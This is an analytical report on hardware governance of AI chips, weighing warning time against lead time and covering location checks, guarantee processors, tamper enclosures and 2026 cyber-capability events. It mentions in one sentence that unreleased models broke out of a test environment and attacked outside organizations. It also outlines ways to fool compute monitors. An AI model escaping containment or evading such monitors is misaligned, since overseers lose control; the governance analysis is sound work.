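# AI crisis warning time and the lead time of hardware governance

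## Warning time, lead time and why they may not match

Hardware governance means using computer chips to check or limit what people do with AI. Researchers have proposed chips that report their location, keep a signed record of their work or refuse to run without a license. A government might want such chips if it decided to limit AI development and could not trust everyone to comply. Engineers would need years to design the chips and install enough of them in data centers, but the government may have only months or weeks after the event that makes it want them.

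Suppose a government decides this month that large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, must stop. The largest runs occupy many thousands of chips for months. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) expected a company that slowed down alone to lose ground to less cautious rivals, and governments have the same fear about each other. The government will therefore hold back its own companies only if a rival country does the same, so it asks its technical advisers how it can verify a halt.

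The advisers would have some measures to offer. Inspectors could visit known data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that countries could start on this at once, provided they let the inspectors in. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews also need no new technology, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), though nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose staff stay loyal.

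But counting chips does not show what they are doing. The same server can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and an inspector might have to read code that companies and armies guard closely to tell which. Advisers may therefore end up recommending a shutdown. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey of the research by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Better verification tools would let them restart. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) explains that nearly any limit milder than switching off the chips depends on a trustworthy account of their use, since a cheater can move forbidden work to chips that nobody monitors effectively.

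In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies pointed to the same gap in an open letter. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi printed the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

### Why chips, and what a governed chip could do

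AI accelerators, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centers, are chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five reasons to start verification with computing power, or "compute". Frontier models require it. Large clusters of chips are physical and hard to hide. Sellers can withhold chips more easily than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy. Inspectors can count chips and work out how much computation they can do. Few companies supply the hardware, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

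Rules aimed at these chips would also not affect most electronics. In 2023, high-end AI chips for data centers were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, or fewer than one in 400,000. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure to argue for narrow regulation.

Chips are becoming a less effective means of controlling AI, though. By one estimate, training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips split evenly among 20 data centers. Each center would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. Chip production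 may also become less concentrated. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which a few manufacturers could implement hardware rules may be about as long as the development work.

The H100, an ordinary accelerator, already has counters for its operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. But engineers built those counters for debugging, and low-level software can access them, so an owner could tamper with them to deceive an inspector. A governed accelerator has built-in or attached features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, that let an outside party verify or limit how it is used, even if the owner objects.

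Location verification estimates how far a chip is from servers at known places by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The reply is an attestation, meaning that the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in its place. Nvidia has a software tool of this general kind that covers about 100,000 GPUs. An outside estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That will usually be enough to tell which country a chip is in, but location data doesn't show what the chip is computing.

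Other mechanisms go further. The think tank CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes offline licensing, in which a chip uses up its license as it works and then slows down or turns off until it gets a new one. A cap on fast connections between chips could keep them out of a large training run while still letting them serve users. The government in the example would most want a signed record of how much computation each run used, which outsiders could check without seeing the model. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and found that those a treaty would need most, including metering on the chip and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature.

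New chips alone would not be enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) stresses that chips already in use would keep running for years outside any such regime. This is why there is interest in retrofits, mechanisms that engineers add to chips or servers already made. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested one candidate, a sensor that measures the electric current a GPU draws. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and ordinary use, and trained a detector on the permitted activities alone. It caught all 188 episodes in which forbidden training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a monitor each would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An operator who secretly trains a model while the detector is learning which activities are permitted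 can also leave it unable to detect such training, without anyone noticing.

### Counting the months

Lead time is the time from the decision to build a mechanism until enough chips in use have it. Warning time runs from the event that first shows a limit may be needed to the date on which the limit must take effect. The head start is the part of the lead time already completed when the warning comes. Together they give the shortfall:

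shortfall = lead time − head start − warning time

If the shortfall is positive, the hardware arrives too late by that amount.

Published estimates of the lead time run from about one year to eight, depending on the mechanism. In an invented example, 80% of a country's accelerators would have a signed record of training work 48 months after the decision to introduce it. A research program has already finished the design, which accounts for 12 of those months. In January a company reports that its newest model can do something dangerous, and the government concludes that a limit must take effect by October, nine months later. The shortfall is 48 − 12 − 9 = 27 months.

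A crash program could speed up only the 36 months of work that remain, and it would have to do that work four times as fast as planned to finish by October. If the country had completed two more years of the work before January, the shortfall at the planned pace would have been three months.

During those 27 months, the government must rely on something else. Inspectors might cover part of that period. Otherwise, the government has only an emergency measure that stops chips or access to them wholesale, whether their use is dangerous or harmless. A head start can therefore be worth having even when it does not eliminate the shortfall, because each month of it means one less month of closed data centers.

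The formula probably underestimates the shortfall because it assumes that work resumes on the day of the warning. If ministers spend four months debating whether the January report was a warning, and engineers wait for them, the shortfall grows to 31 months. A head start is also measured by finished work rather than years elapsed, so a program that has run for three years but solved only six months' worth of problems provides a head start of six months. The threshold for "enough chips" also rises as training methods improve, because smaller clusters become dangerous and a mechanism has to cover more of them before the limit is effective.

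### Two clocks

Warnings come in different kinds. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside organizations. A capability jump occurs when a new model can do something dangerous that earlier models could not. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for example, showed far greater skill at cyberattack and defense than earlier models. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, discuss both events in *Should We Pace AI Self-Improvement?* (2026). A political shock is a scandal, election or conflict that changes what legislators will support, whether or not AI has changed.

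A jump in AI capability can become a political shock. In a scenario by Scher and Thiergart, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China, afraid of what comes next, threatens war unless American AI development slows. The US government suddenly needs a way to prove to China that it is showing restraint.

After a warning, hardware controls can miss either of two deadlines. The first is when the harm arrives, and the time until then is the warning time in the formula. The second is when too few politicians and voters still back a limit. Political scientists call the period of sufficient support a policy window.

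In the example above, suppose the danger is further off than the government feared, but public attention fades after a year. Parliament passes a mandate in June, and the engineers, working at the planned speed, still need until the third January after the warning. For two of those three years, the mandate has to survive lobbying, budget cuts and perhaps a new government while few voters are watching. But lasting public support doesn't help if the danger does arrive in October.

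The type of warning affects whether the tighter time limit comes from the danger itself or from fading political support. A capability jump may start the countdown to danger without creating political support, since nobody has yet been harmed. A warning shot tends to start the countdown and create support. A political shock may create support without starting the countdown. This is perhaps the best case for hardware, because legislators are willing to act while engineers still have time, but it is also the case where the mandate is most likely to address something other than the danger.

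Nobody can confidently predict when dangerous AI capabilities will arrive. Fist and Khan cannot rule out capability jumps as large as Mythos every week, or even every day, once AI systems do most AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so government preparations that begin after such capabilities arrive would come too late. Scher and Thiergart worry that hardware safeguards may fail even if they arrive on time. Chips are slow to replace, and those designed with today's attackers in mind may not stop one with 100,000 expert-level AI systems.

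The timing of political support is a little easier to observe, but opinion polls are a poor guide to it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) starts from an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. People say they worry about AI for reasons ranging from electricity use to jobs to cyberattacks, so a majority like that can last for years without agreeing on a rule for chips.

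### Whether to prepare, and whether a crisis has to come first

People who accept all of this still disagree about whether it is worth preparing these mechanisms before anyone wants them. O'Gara and colleagues argue that research on them "cannot be purely reactive" because the lead time is so long, and that researchers should give policymakers tools they may later choose not to use. Fist and Khan expect that if serious risks appear and nothing is ready, public pressure could produce draconian laws, and they give a proposed ban on AI data centers as an example. CNAS also warns that rushed mechanisms may force a sharp choice between security and usability.

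Winter and Bullock go furthest in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that if AI may soon change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds of a good outcome even slightly will justify its cost. This argument would support almost any precaution, so it cannot help a government choose among them.

As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 10% chance that a government will need the mechanism, and that preparing now would make it available 12 months sooner. On average, preparing would save 1.2 months of blunt measures, such as closing the country's AI data centers. Closing them for that long would cost a great deal, so even an expensive program could pay for itself. But this holds only if the mechanism works and its design is not out of date when the warning comes. The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed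 about whether it would work. The pessimists thought verification between states was impossible, while the optimists estimated that it would take tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale.

More money cannot answer the objection that hardware governance could concentrate power. Baker and colleagues, who favor verification, warn that without guardrails it could expose secrets and concentrate information and power in few hands. A government that can switch off chips could also do so for bad reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to such fears about one proposed US–Chinese slowdown. The article concedes that enforcement can justify a wider growth of state power, as drug prohibition did with no-knock raids, but guesses that the direct effect of the chip rules would be to raise prices by a few percent. Computing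 power gets about 30% cheaper every year, so a 3% rise would set buyers back by about a month. This answers the concern about price well enough, but hardly addresses the wider growth of state power.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "preparing" includes. Research, standards and pilot projects cost little and give nobody control over anyone's chips. Putting a working mechanism into every chip sold takes up most of the lead time, and it is also what the critics fear. In their letter, the employees ask for tools but leave open whether anyone should use them. Someone can want the designs finished and still oppose installing them, though this would mean a smaller head start.

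The other dispute is political, because legislatures may not require such chips until something has gone badly wrong. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. In calmer times, they write, lobbyists appear to have turned the US Congress away from AI regulation by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

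There is also evidence that governments can act on expert warnings before a disaster occurs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces how such warnings in 2023 led 28 countries to sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and how by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. However, these steps demanded little of the signatories, and none required manufacturers to change their chips.

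A crisis also does not guarantee a mandate to regulate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Each side compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A disaster would hurt leader and follower alike, so the harm lowers both payoffs equally and cancels out of the comparison. A warning shot that persuades both sides that a disaster would be worse than they had thought therefore gives neither a new reason to slow down. Under some beliefs about the rival, it even speeds up the race. In the model, regulators can solve this by changing the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm. A crisis therefore helps only if it leads legislators to act, which the model cannot predict because it describes only the racers.

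If mandates do need a crisis, any head start has to come from work that no law requires. Some of that work exists. Nvidia's location tool covers roughly as many GPUs as a single frontier developer might use to train one model. Kimpson's sensor has passed a laboratory test. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering company Amodo describes a pilot system it is building to check declared work by running it again. The pilot covers one rack of Nvidia chips.

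## How long a governed AI chip takes to design, build and spread

Nvidia's location tool, Kimpson's sensor and Amodo's pilot rack each check one thing about a chip or its work. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would be a single device that could check many things, including compliance with rules not yet written. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports for the British government research agency ARIA, sets out the idea. Ansari considers flexHEG the most comprehensive of the verification designs.

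No company has put a complete flexHEG into production, so forecasters can only estimate its lead time. Their estimates differ partly because they have different devices in mind, and partly because they choose different start and end points for the lead time.

### The processor, the enclosure and the rules

A flexHEG has a small extra chip, the guarantee processor, next to the accelerator. Ideally, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this processor, which checks the traffic against a rule and signs a statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. The owner can show the statement to an inspector without revealing the model or its code. The guarantee processor is much simpler than an accelerator, so its designers could publish its full design for outsiders to examine without giving away Nvidia's trade secrets.

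Measuring the computation is difficult because thousands of accelerators in a training run keep exchanging results. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second of the three reports, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose that each guarantee processor keep a list of all the accelerators that could have contributed to its data, with the number of operations each has done. The processor would attach this list to whatever its accelerator sends out. The receiving processor would add any new accelerators to its own list and keep the higher number for any already listed.

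Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add the 3,000 operations behind B's result to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With a list of each accelerator's operations, A can avoid counting its own 2,000 twice and report the correct total of 3,000. For a cluster of a million accelerators, the list would be only about 30 megabytes.

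A cheater could still save a half-trained model, end the run and load the model into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest slowing this down. If the processors halt every run at 10^26 operations and hold back unexplained data for three months, a cheater would need about ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27. That would probably deter a company racing its competitors, but a patient government might accept the wait.

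None of this works if the owner can open the device and rewire it, so the accelerator and the guarantee processor sit together in a secure enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has broken in, while a tamper-responsive one reacts to the break-in on its own. In one version, a mesh of fine wire runs through the walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and the device then erases its secret keys or destroys the accelerator, for instance by discharging capacitors into it.

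Tamper-detecting enclosures are awkward to engineer. The sensors need a battery to keep working if someone cuts the power. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or coolant could also let an attacker in. A large enclosure around many accelerators is quicker to design than a small one, but technicians will need to open it for repairs more often because it holds more accelerators. According to Petrie and Aarne, states can probably defeat even the best enclosures now on sale, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

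How secure the enclosure must be depends on what a government wants from it. If the government wants to check how a company has used its chips, the enclosure only needs to show evidence of tampering, as long as inspectors can visit. Guaranteeing how the company will use them in the future is much harder, because the enclosure must disable a chip before an attacker gains control of it.

The design is flexible because its rules are software. The guarantee processor accepts a new rule only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it, such as three governments out of five. Offline licensing makes sure that owners install new rules, because each license also states the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of how often a chip might have to update. An owner could then ignore a new rule for up to three months, although the governments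 could agree on a shorter interval if they expected trouble.

Governments could install the hardware before agreeing on a limit, leave it unrestricted until a warning came, and then have a limit in force within months. Buyers, however, would have to accept a device without knowing what rules it would enforce. Petrie and Aarne consider promising owners a minimum level of use that no update could take away. But if someone found a security flaw in that minimum version, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

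### Software, retrofit or a new chip

Engineers could add these functions in four ways, and the quickest are the least secure.

The simplest mechanism is software on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators. The hardware uses built-in keys to sign a record of the code and data each machine loads, and an auditor compares this record with what the developer has declared. The record can show what a machine did, but it can't stop the developer from running something else. In April 2025, Nvidia's version of the underlying security feature covered only one server at a time, while large training runs use thousands.

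Firmware, the low-level code inside a chip, is harder to replace because the chip checks the manufacturer's signature before running it. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives a rough estimate of three months to develop a basic licensing system in firmware and six months for a more robust one. Such a system would probably be simpler to develop than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a license does not have to distinguish between kinds of computation. However, an attacker with physical access to the chip can make it accept forged firmware by disturbing its voltage while it checks the signature.

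For a retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favor the network card, which already handles the traffic between servers and can read an accelerator's memory. Data centers can also replace it without replacing the accelerator, and Amazon uses its own cards in racks of Nvidia chips. But an attacker could detach a separate card more easily than part of the accelerator itself. Large cloud companies have also built their own networking equipment and would have to pay to change it.

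The most secure option is to build the guarantee processor into new accelerators. Petrie describes another version in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), with thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and shuts it down when the license runs out. Ansari reports that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but suspects that they would need to be larger to withstand attackers who measure the chip's power use to extract secrets. Both versions need the manufacturer's help, and neither can be added to chips already sold.

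O'Gara and colleagues favor mechanisms that work on existing accelerators over major redesigns, which could take several years to reach production. This seems right for domestic regulation. A company would struggle to hide from its own government a serious attempt to break the software, so moderate security may be enough. But a state that controls its own data centers does not face this difficulty.

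A government can pursue more than one of these options. The programs that check whether a workload complies with a rule can run first as ordinary software and later on a guarantee processor, so work on the quick options also provides a head start on the secure ones.

### From specification to delivery

Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, but Petrie and Aarne mention sources that put a major architecture change at three years from design to rollout. The table divides a project of roughly that length into stages and adds the work before and after it. The durations are illustrative assumptions, except for the time to replace old chips, which follows Petrie and Aarne's estimate. A team of 20 people would put in 30 person-years during the 18 months of design, within the 10 to 40 that Petrie and Aarne expect the guarantee processor to need.

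| Stage | Work | Months | What a rival state would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Decide what the chip must prove and which attackers it must resist | 6 | A say in both decisions |
| Standard | Agree on a design, its interfaces and its tests | 12 | A vote |
| Design | Develop the processor and enclosure and fit them to the accelerator | 18 | The plans, with reasons for each choice |
| Verification | Simulate the design and search for errors | 6 | A review by its own experts |
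| Tape-out | Send the final layout to the factory and make the masks for printing it | 1 | Proof that the layout matches the agreed design |
| Fabrication | Print the circuits on silicon wafers | 4 | Observers and cameras in the factory |
| Packaging | Join the chip to its memory and other parts | 1 | The same |
| Security testing | Attack finished devices | 6 | Its own random samples |
| Shipment | Deliver and install the devices | 2 | Tamper-evident packaging |
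| Replacement | Wait for new chips to displace old ones | 32–47 | A register of chips, and inspections |

In this example, the manufacturer starts after 18 months and delivers 38 months later. Old chips take another three or four years to become unimportant at the frontier, so the whole process takes seven to nine years.

Some stages could overlap, but others could take longer than planned. If security testing finds a flaw in the silicon, the engineers would have to correct the design and then repeat tape-out, fabrication and packaging, which would take at least six months. Nvidia introduces a new data center architecture every one to two years, according to the online forecast *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, so a team that misses one generation may have to wait that long for the next. Manufacturers can make small changes to a finished chip much faster, as Nvidia did with the A800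 for China, but adding a guarantee processor is a larger change.

The 18 months before the manufacturer starts are easy to overlook. Petrie and colleagues point out that no suitable standards exist for some of the parts, such as tamper protection for AI chips. A legislature that wanted to require such protection today would have to wait for someone to write a standard it could refer to.

A government that regulates only its own companies could write the standard itself and hire a laboratory to test the chips. Rival governments need some way to check each other at each stage. The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses how this might work.

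The first difficulty is the design, because a hidden weakness can be almost impossible to find afterward. Cryptographers have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting one in an American encryption standard, so China would have reason to be wary of an American security chip. The two countries could examine an existing design line by line or develop a new one together. If they can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the second processor raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip. The increase might be worth paying if it saved a year of negotiation, but the countries would still need an enclosure that both trusted.

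Each country would also need to know that the factory had followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the manufacturing equipment to the approved design, posting observers from each bloc, and testing one finished device in every 1,000. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance is more than 99% for 5,000 altered devices but less than 10% for 100. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a secret training program, which needs thousands of chips, than the theft of a finished model, which might need only one altered device. It also depends on testers recognizing an altered device.

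Ansari gives a reason not to save time by reducing oversight of the factory. Even a state with specialized laboratories could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one, but a weakness it planted during design or manufacture would affect every chip in the production run.

In an emergency, countries could start with an interim standard and replace it later. Petrie and colleagues describe a path on which companies first adopt stronger chip security to protect their models, and the US government then requires it for exports. If a crisis led governments to seek an agreement, they would use these systems while they developed something both sides could trust. This would give them a head start without a treaty, although the early systems would come from American companies and China would have had no part in designing them.

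### What the published estimates count

In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart give some of the shortest estimates. They expect adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers to take one to three years. They estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for these chips to saturate the stock.

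These figures assume political will like that in the United States after September 11, 2001. Scher and Thiergart describe their assumptions as very optimistic and their estimates as quick, preliminary and mostly low-confidence. Two to five years is already an estimate for a crash program, so shortening it further to account for urgency would count the urgency twice.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new designs launched. The total of 3.7 to 7.9 years is counted from when the manufacturer begins active work, so it leaves out the months or years that governments spend agreeing on what they want. They expect firmware or a retrofit to take two to four years if the new parts are easy to integrate. Otherwise, everyone would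 have to wait for the manufacturers to redesign their chips.

CNAS had made a similar estimate a year earlier. According to Ansari, the CNAS (2024) report on on-chip governance estimated that development would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years, and that the chips would then take four years to spread widely enough. That adds up to five and a half to eight years.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives a much longer estimate, although it draws on the same report. Its author reads CNAS as allowing four to eight years to develop fully tamper-proof chips, subtracts a year for progress since then, and adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centers, for a total of six to twelve years from early 2026. The two readings may refer to different levels of security, since chips that can resist a state are much harder to develop than chips that only show signs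 of tampering. For retrofits that only show signs of tampering, the paper forecasts three to eight years. It adds about a year to both forecasts if serious work starts only after governments have drafted a policy.

Most of this time goes into work that has to happen in sequence, such as fitting the device to each accelerator, manufacturing it and replacing old chips, rather than into research. Hiring ten times as many researchers would therefore not speed it up much. Petrie and Aarne divide the research into four projects that would need between 50 and 90 person-years in total. They estimate that the whole effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is very little by the standards of the AI industry.

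Even the cheap part of this work has hardly begun. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and engineers demonstrated an early prototype that month. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. But *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* found no active flexHEG projects by early 2026 and attributed this to high costs and weak commercial demand. If a well-funded project began at the end of 2026, Petrie and Aarne's estimate for an easy retrofit would put deployment between late 2028 and late 2030.

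Ansari's assessment from April 2026 is consistent with this. It classes mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Physical inspection is currently deployable. Software that verifies location is near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. FlexHEGs require research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The 2024 prototype doesn't really contradict this, since it measured only power use. The classes describe how mature a technology is rather than how many months remain, so a country could move flexHEGs up a class and still be years from having enough of them.

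For new chips, a reasonable central estimate seems to be about three years to develop them and three years to replace existing chips, plus time for rivals to reach any agreement. A retrofit might take half as long. The replacement period is the easiest part to check, because it depends mainly on how fast companies buy new chips.

### How fast governed chips spread

Suppose that from a certain day, every new accelerator is governed. Call the stock of computing power on that day S, and suppose that the total doubles every *d* months. After *t* months, the total is S × 2^(t/d). If no one retires any old chips, they still provide S, so their share of the total has fallen to 2^(−t/d). The rest is governed:

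governed share = 1 − 2^(−t/d)

If total computing power doubles every nine months, half of it is governed after nine months, three-quarters after 18, and 90% after about 30. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 30 months.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited a measurement by the research institute Epoch AI that the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubled every ten months. At this rate, governed chips would provide 90% of computing power after 33 months and 99% after five and a half years. They would make up a smaller share of the number of chips, because newer chips are faster.

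The formula fits the estimates fairly well. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years for replacement corresponds to a governed share of 89% to 96%. Scher and Thiergart's lower figure for new chips, two years, looks harder to achieve. If development took one of those years, governed chips would have only 12 months to spread and would reach a 56% share.

The result depends heavily on how fast the stock of chips grows. If it doubles every seven months, governed chips make up 90% of the stock in less than two years, but if it doubles every 18 months, they take five years. A slump in AI investment or an agreement to limit purchases of new chips would therefore delay the spread of governed chips, because there would be fewer new chips to outweigh the old ones. A government's efforts to slow AI may thus hinder its efforts to govern AI chips.

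The governed share also depends on whether all manufacturers comply. If a fifth of new computing power came from companies outside the agreement, the governed share would reach 72% after 33 months instead of 90%, and could never exceed 80%. China is trying to build up its own chip industry, so the gap could become serious if China stayed outside the agreement.

### Why the remaining chips still matter

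Even when governed chips make up 90% of the world's computing power, the other 10% equals all the computing power that existed on the day the first governed chip went on sale. If that was enough to train a dangerous model then, the ungoverned chips can still train one.

The stock of ungoverned computing power also grows during development. If development takes three years and the stock doubles every ten months, it will be about 12 times as large at the end as at the beginning. Each further delay of ten months doubles it again. This growth is a strong reason to start early, but the formula in the first section leaves it out because it accounts for a late start only as lost time.

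Better training methods also make the old chips more useful. After 33 months of the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier, a cheater could do with one chip what used to take about 20. The problem will ease as old chips break down or become too expensive to run, but a government training a model in secret might accept a high electricity bill.

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about this. They argue that better methods also help those with the most computing power, who will stay ahead and can use their more capable systems to defend against weaker ones. An international agreement would then need to govern only the frontier as it moves. This is plausible as long as the frontier keeps moving, but under a pause, compliant companies would stand still while a cheater with old chips caught up. The argument is also weak if a model of fixed ability, such as one that can help design a biological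 weapon, is dangerous no matter how advanced everyone else's models are.

Aarne and Petrie still recommend a census of the old chips, based on manufacturers' records and followed by random inspections to check that nobody is collecting unregistered chips into a large cluster. They expect good coverage, because relatively few multinational companies own most data center chips and already keep records for export controls. They would probably exempt the graphics cards in home computers, which are hard to assemble into a cluster unnoticed. Secret government data centers are the main weakness, since a state could pressure its companies to falsify their records.

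Owners could also send some of the registered chips back for a retrofit. If they retrofit or scrap a fraction *r* of the old computing power, and the total keeps growing as before, the governed share after time *t* becomes 1 − (1 − r) × 2^(−t/d), where *d* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of ten months, new chips alone would take 23 months to bring the share to 80%. If owners retrofitted or scrapped 60% of the old stock, it would take ten months. But someone would have to manufacture and install the retrofit parts in that time. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the world probably had a few million high-performance AI chips. They estimated that mass-producing even simple sensors for them could take from many months to a couple of years.

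## The notice given by AI events in 2026

A retrofit that takes a year or more to mass-produce would have come too late as a response to the clearest AI warning of 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, and an OpenAI model nearly matched it at cyberattacks the same month. Models that anyone can download would have caught up between August and November if they trailed the leaders by the usual gap.

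### From private test to public warning

Anthropic's staff suspected during training that Mythos would be unusually capable. They spent 24 hours checking its behavior before letting colleagues use it widely, a precaution the company had never taken. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on February 24. The company's security researchers then tested the model for about a month. On April 7, Anthropic announced the model but gave access only to a small group of partners, mainly organizations that maintain important software.

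*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes Mythos's skill at attacking software to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, since the model was not trained specifically for this. In tests, Mythos turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Engineers without security training asked Mythos in the evening for a way to take over a computer remotely and had a working attack by the next morning.

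In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was correct, but its staff were already using Mythos. Anyone who judged the danger from published results had no notice before April 7. Governments could have gained up to six weeks if the company had reported the model as soon as staff began to use it. Some government bodies tested Mythos before the announcement, so a few officials had part of this time.

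Analysts were still arguing in June about how large the jump was. Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 tests and finds that GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos but clearly behind the version Anthropic's partners received. The partners' version was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

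Mythos improved mainly at exploiting flaws. It may not have been much better than older models at finding them, since Anthropic was also funding the search with up to $100 million in free use for its partners. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. These doubts are reasonable, but a government that waited for Epoch AI to resolve them would have lost two months.

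The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a small company's network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. So OpenAI had partly caught up within weeks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two newer OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, had broken into a better-defended network in every completed run.

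Governments have more to fear from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a company can withdraw access to a closed model but nobody can recall copies of an open one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open models perform like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar lag for a newer open model. At the lag UK AISI found, open models would match April's closed models sometime from August to November. The institute cautions that open models may not repeat a jump as large as Mythos on the usual schedule.

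The first widespread trouble did come at about that time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says the cyber risks of AI began to materialize in October, when researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws, including one in the web programming language PHP. That was a little over six months after the announcement. Disclosure is also how defenders get flaws fixed, so the wave doesn't prove that attackers had caught up.

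### What governments did with the time

The first official response came within hours. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to make sure they were protecting their systems, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported.

Rules took longer. In May, the White House postponed the signing of an executive order on advanced AI. Earlier drafts had asked developers to give the government access to new models 90 days before release. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the version President Trump signed on June 2 asked for 30 days, and developers could decline.

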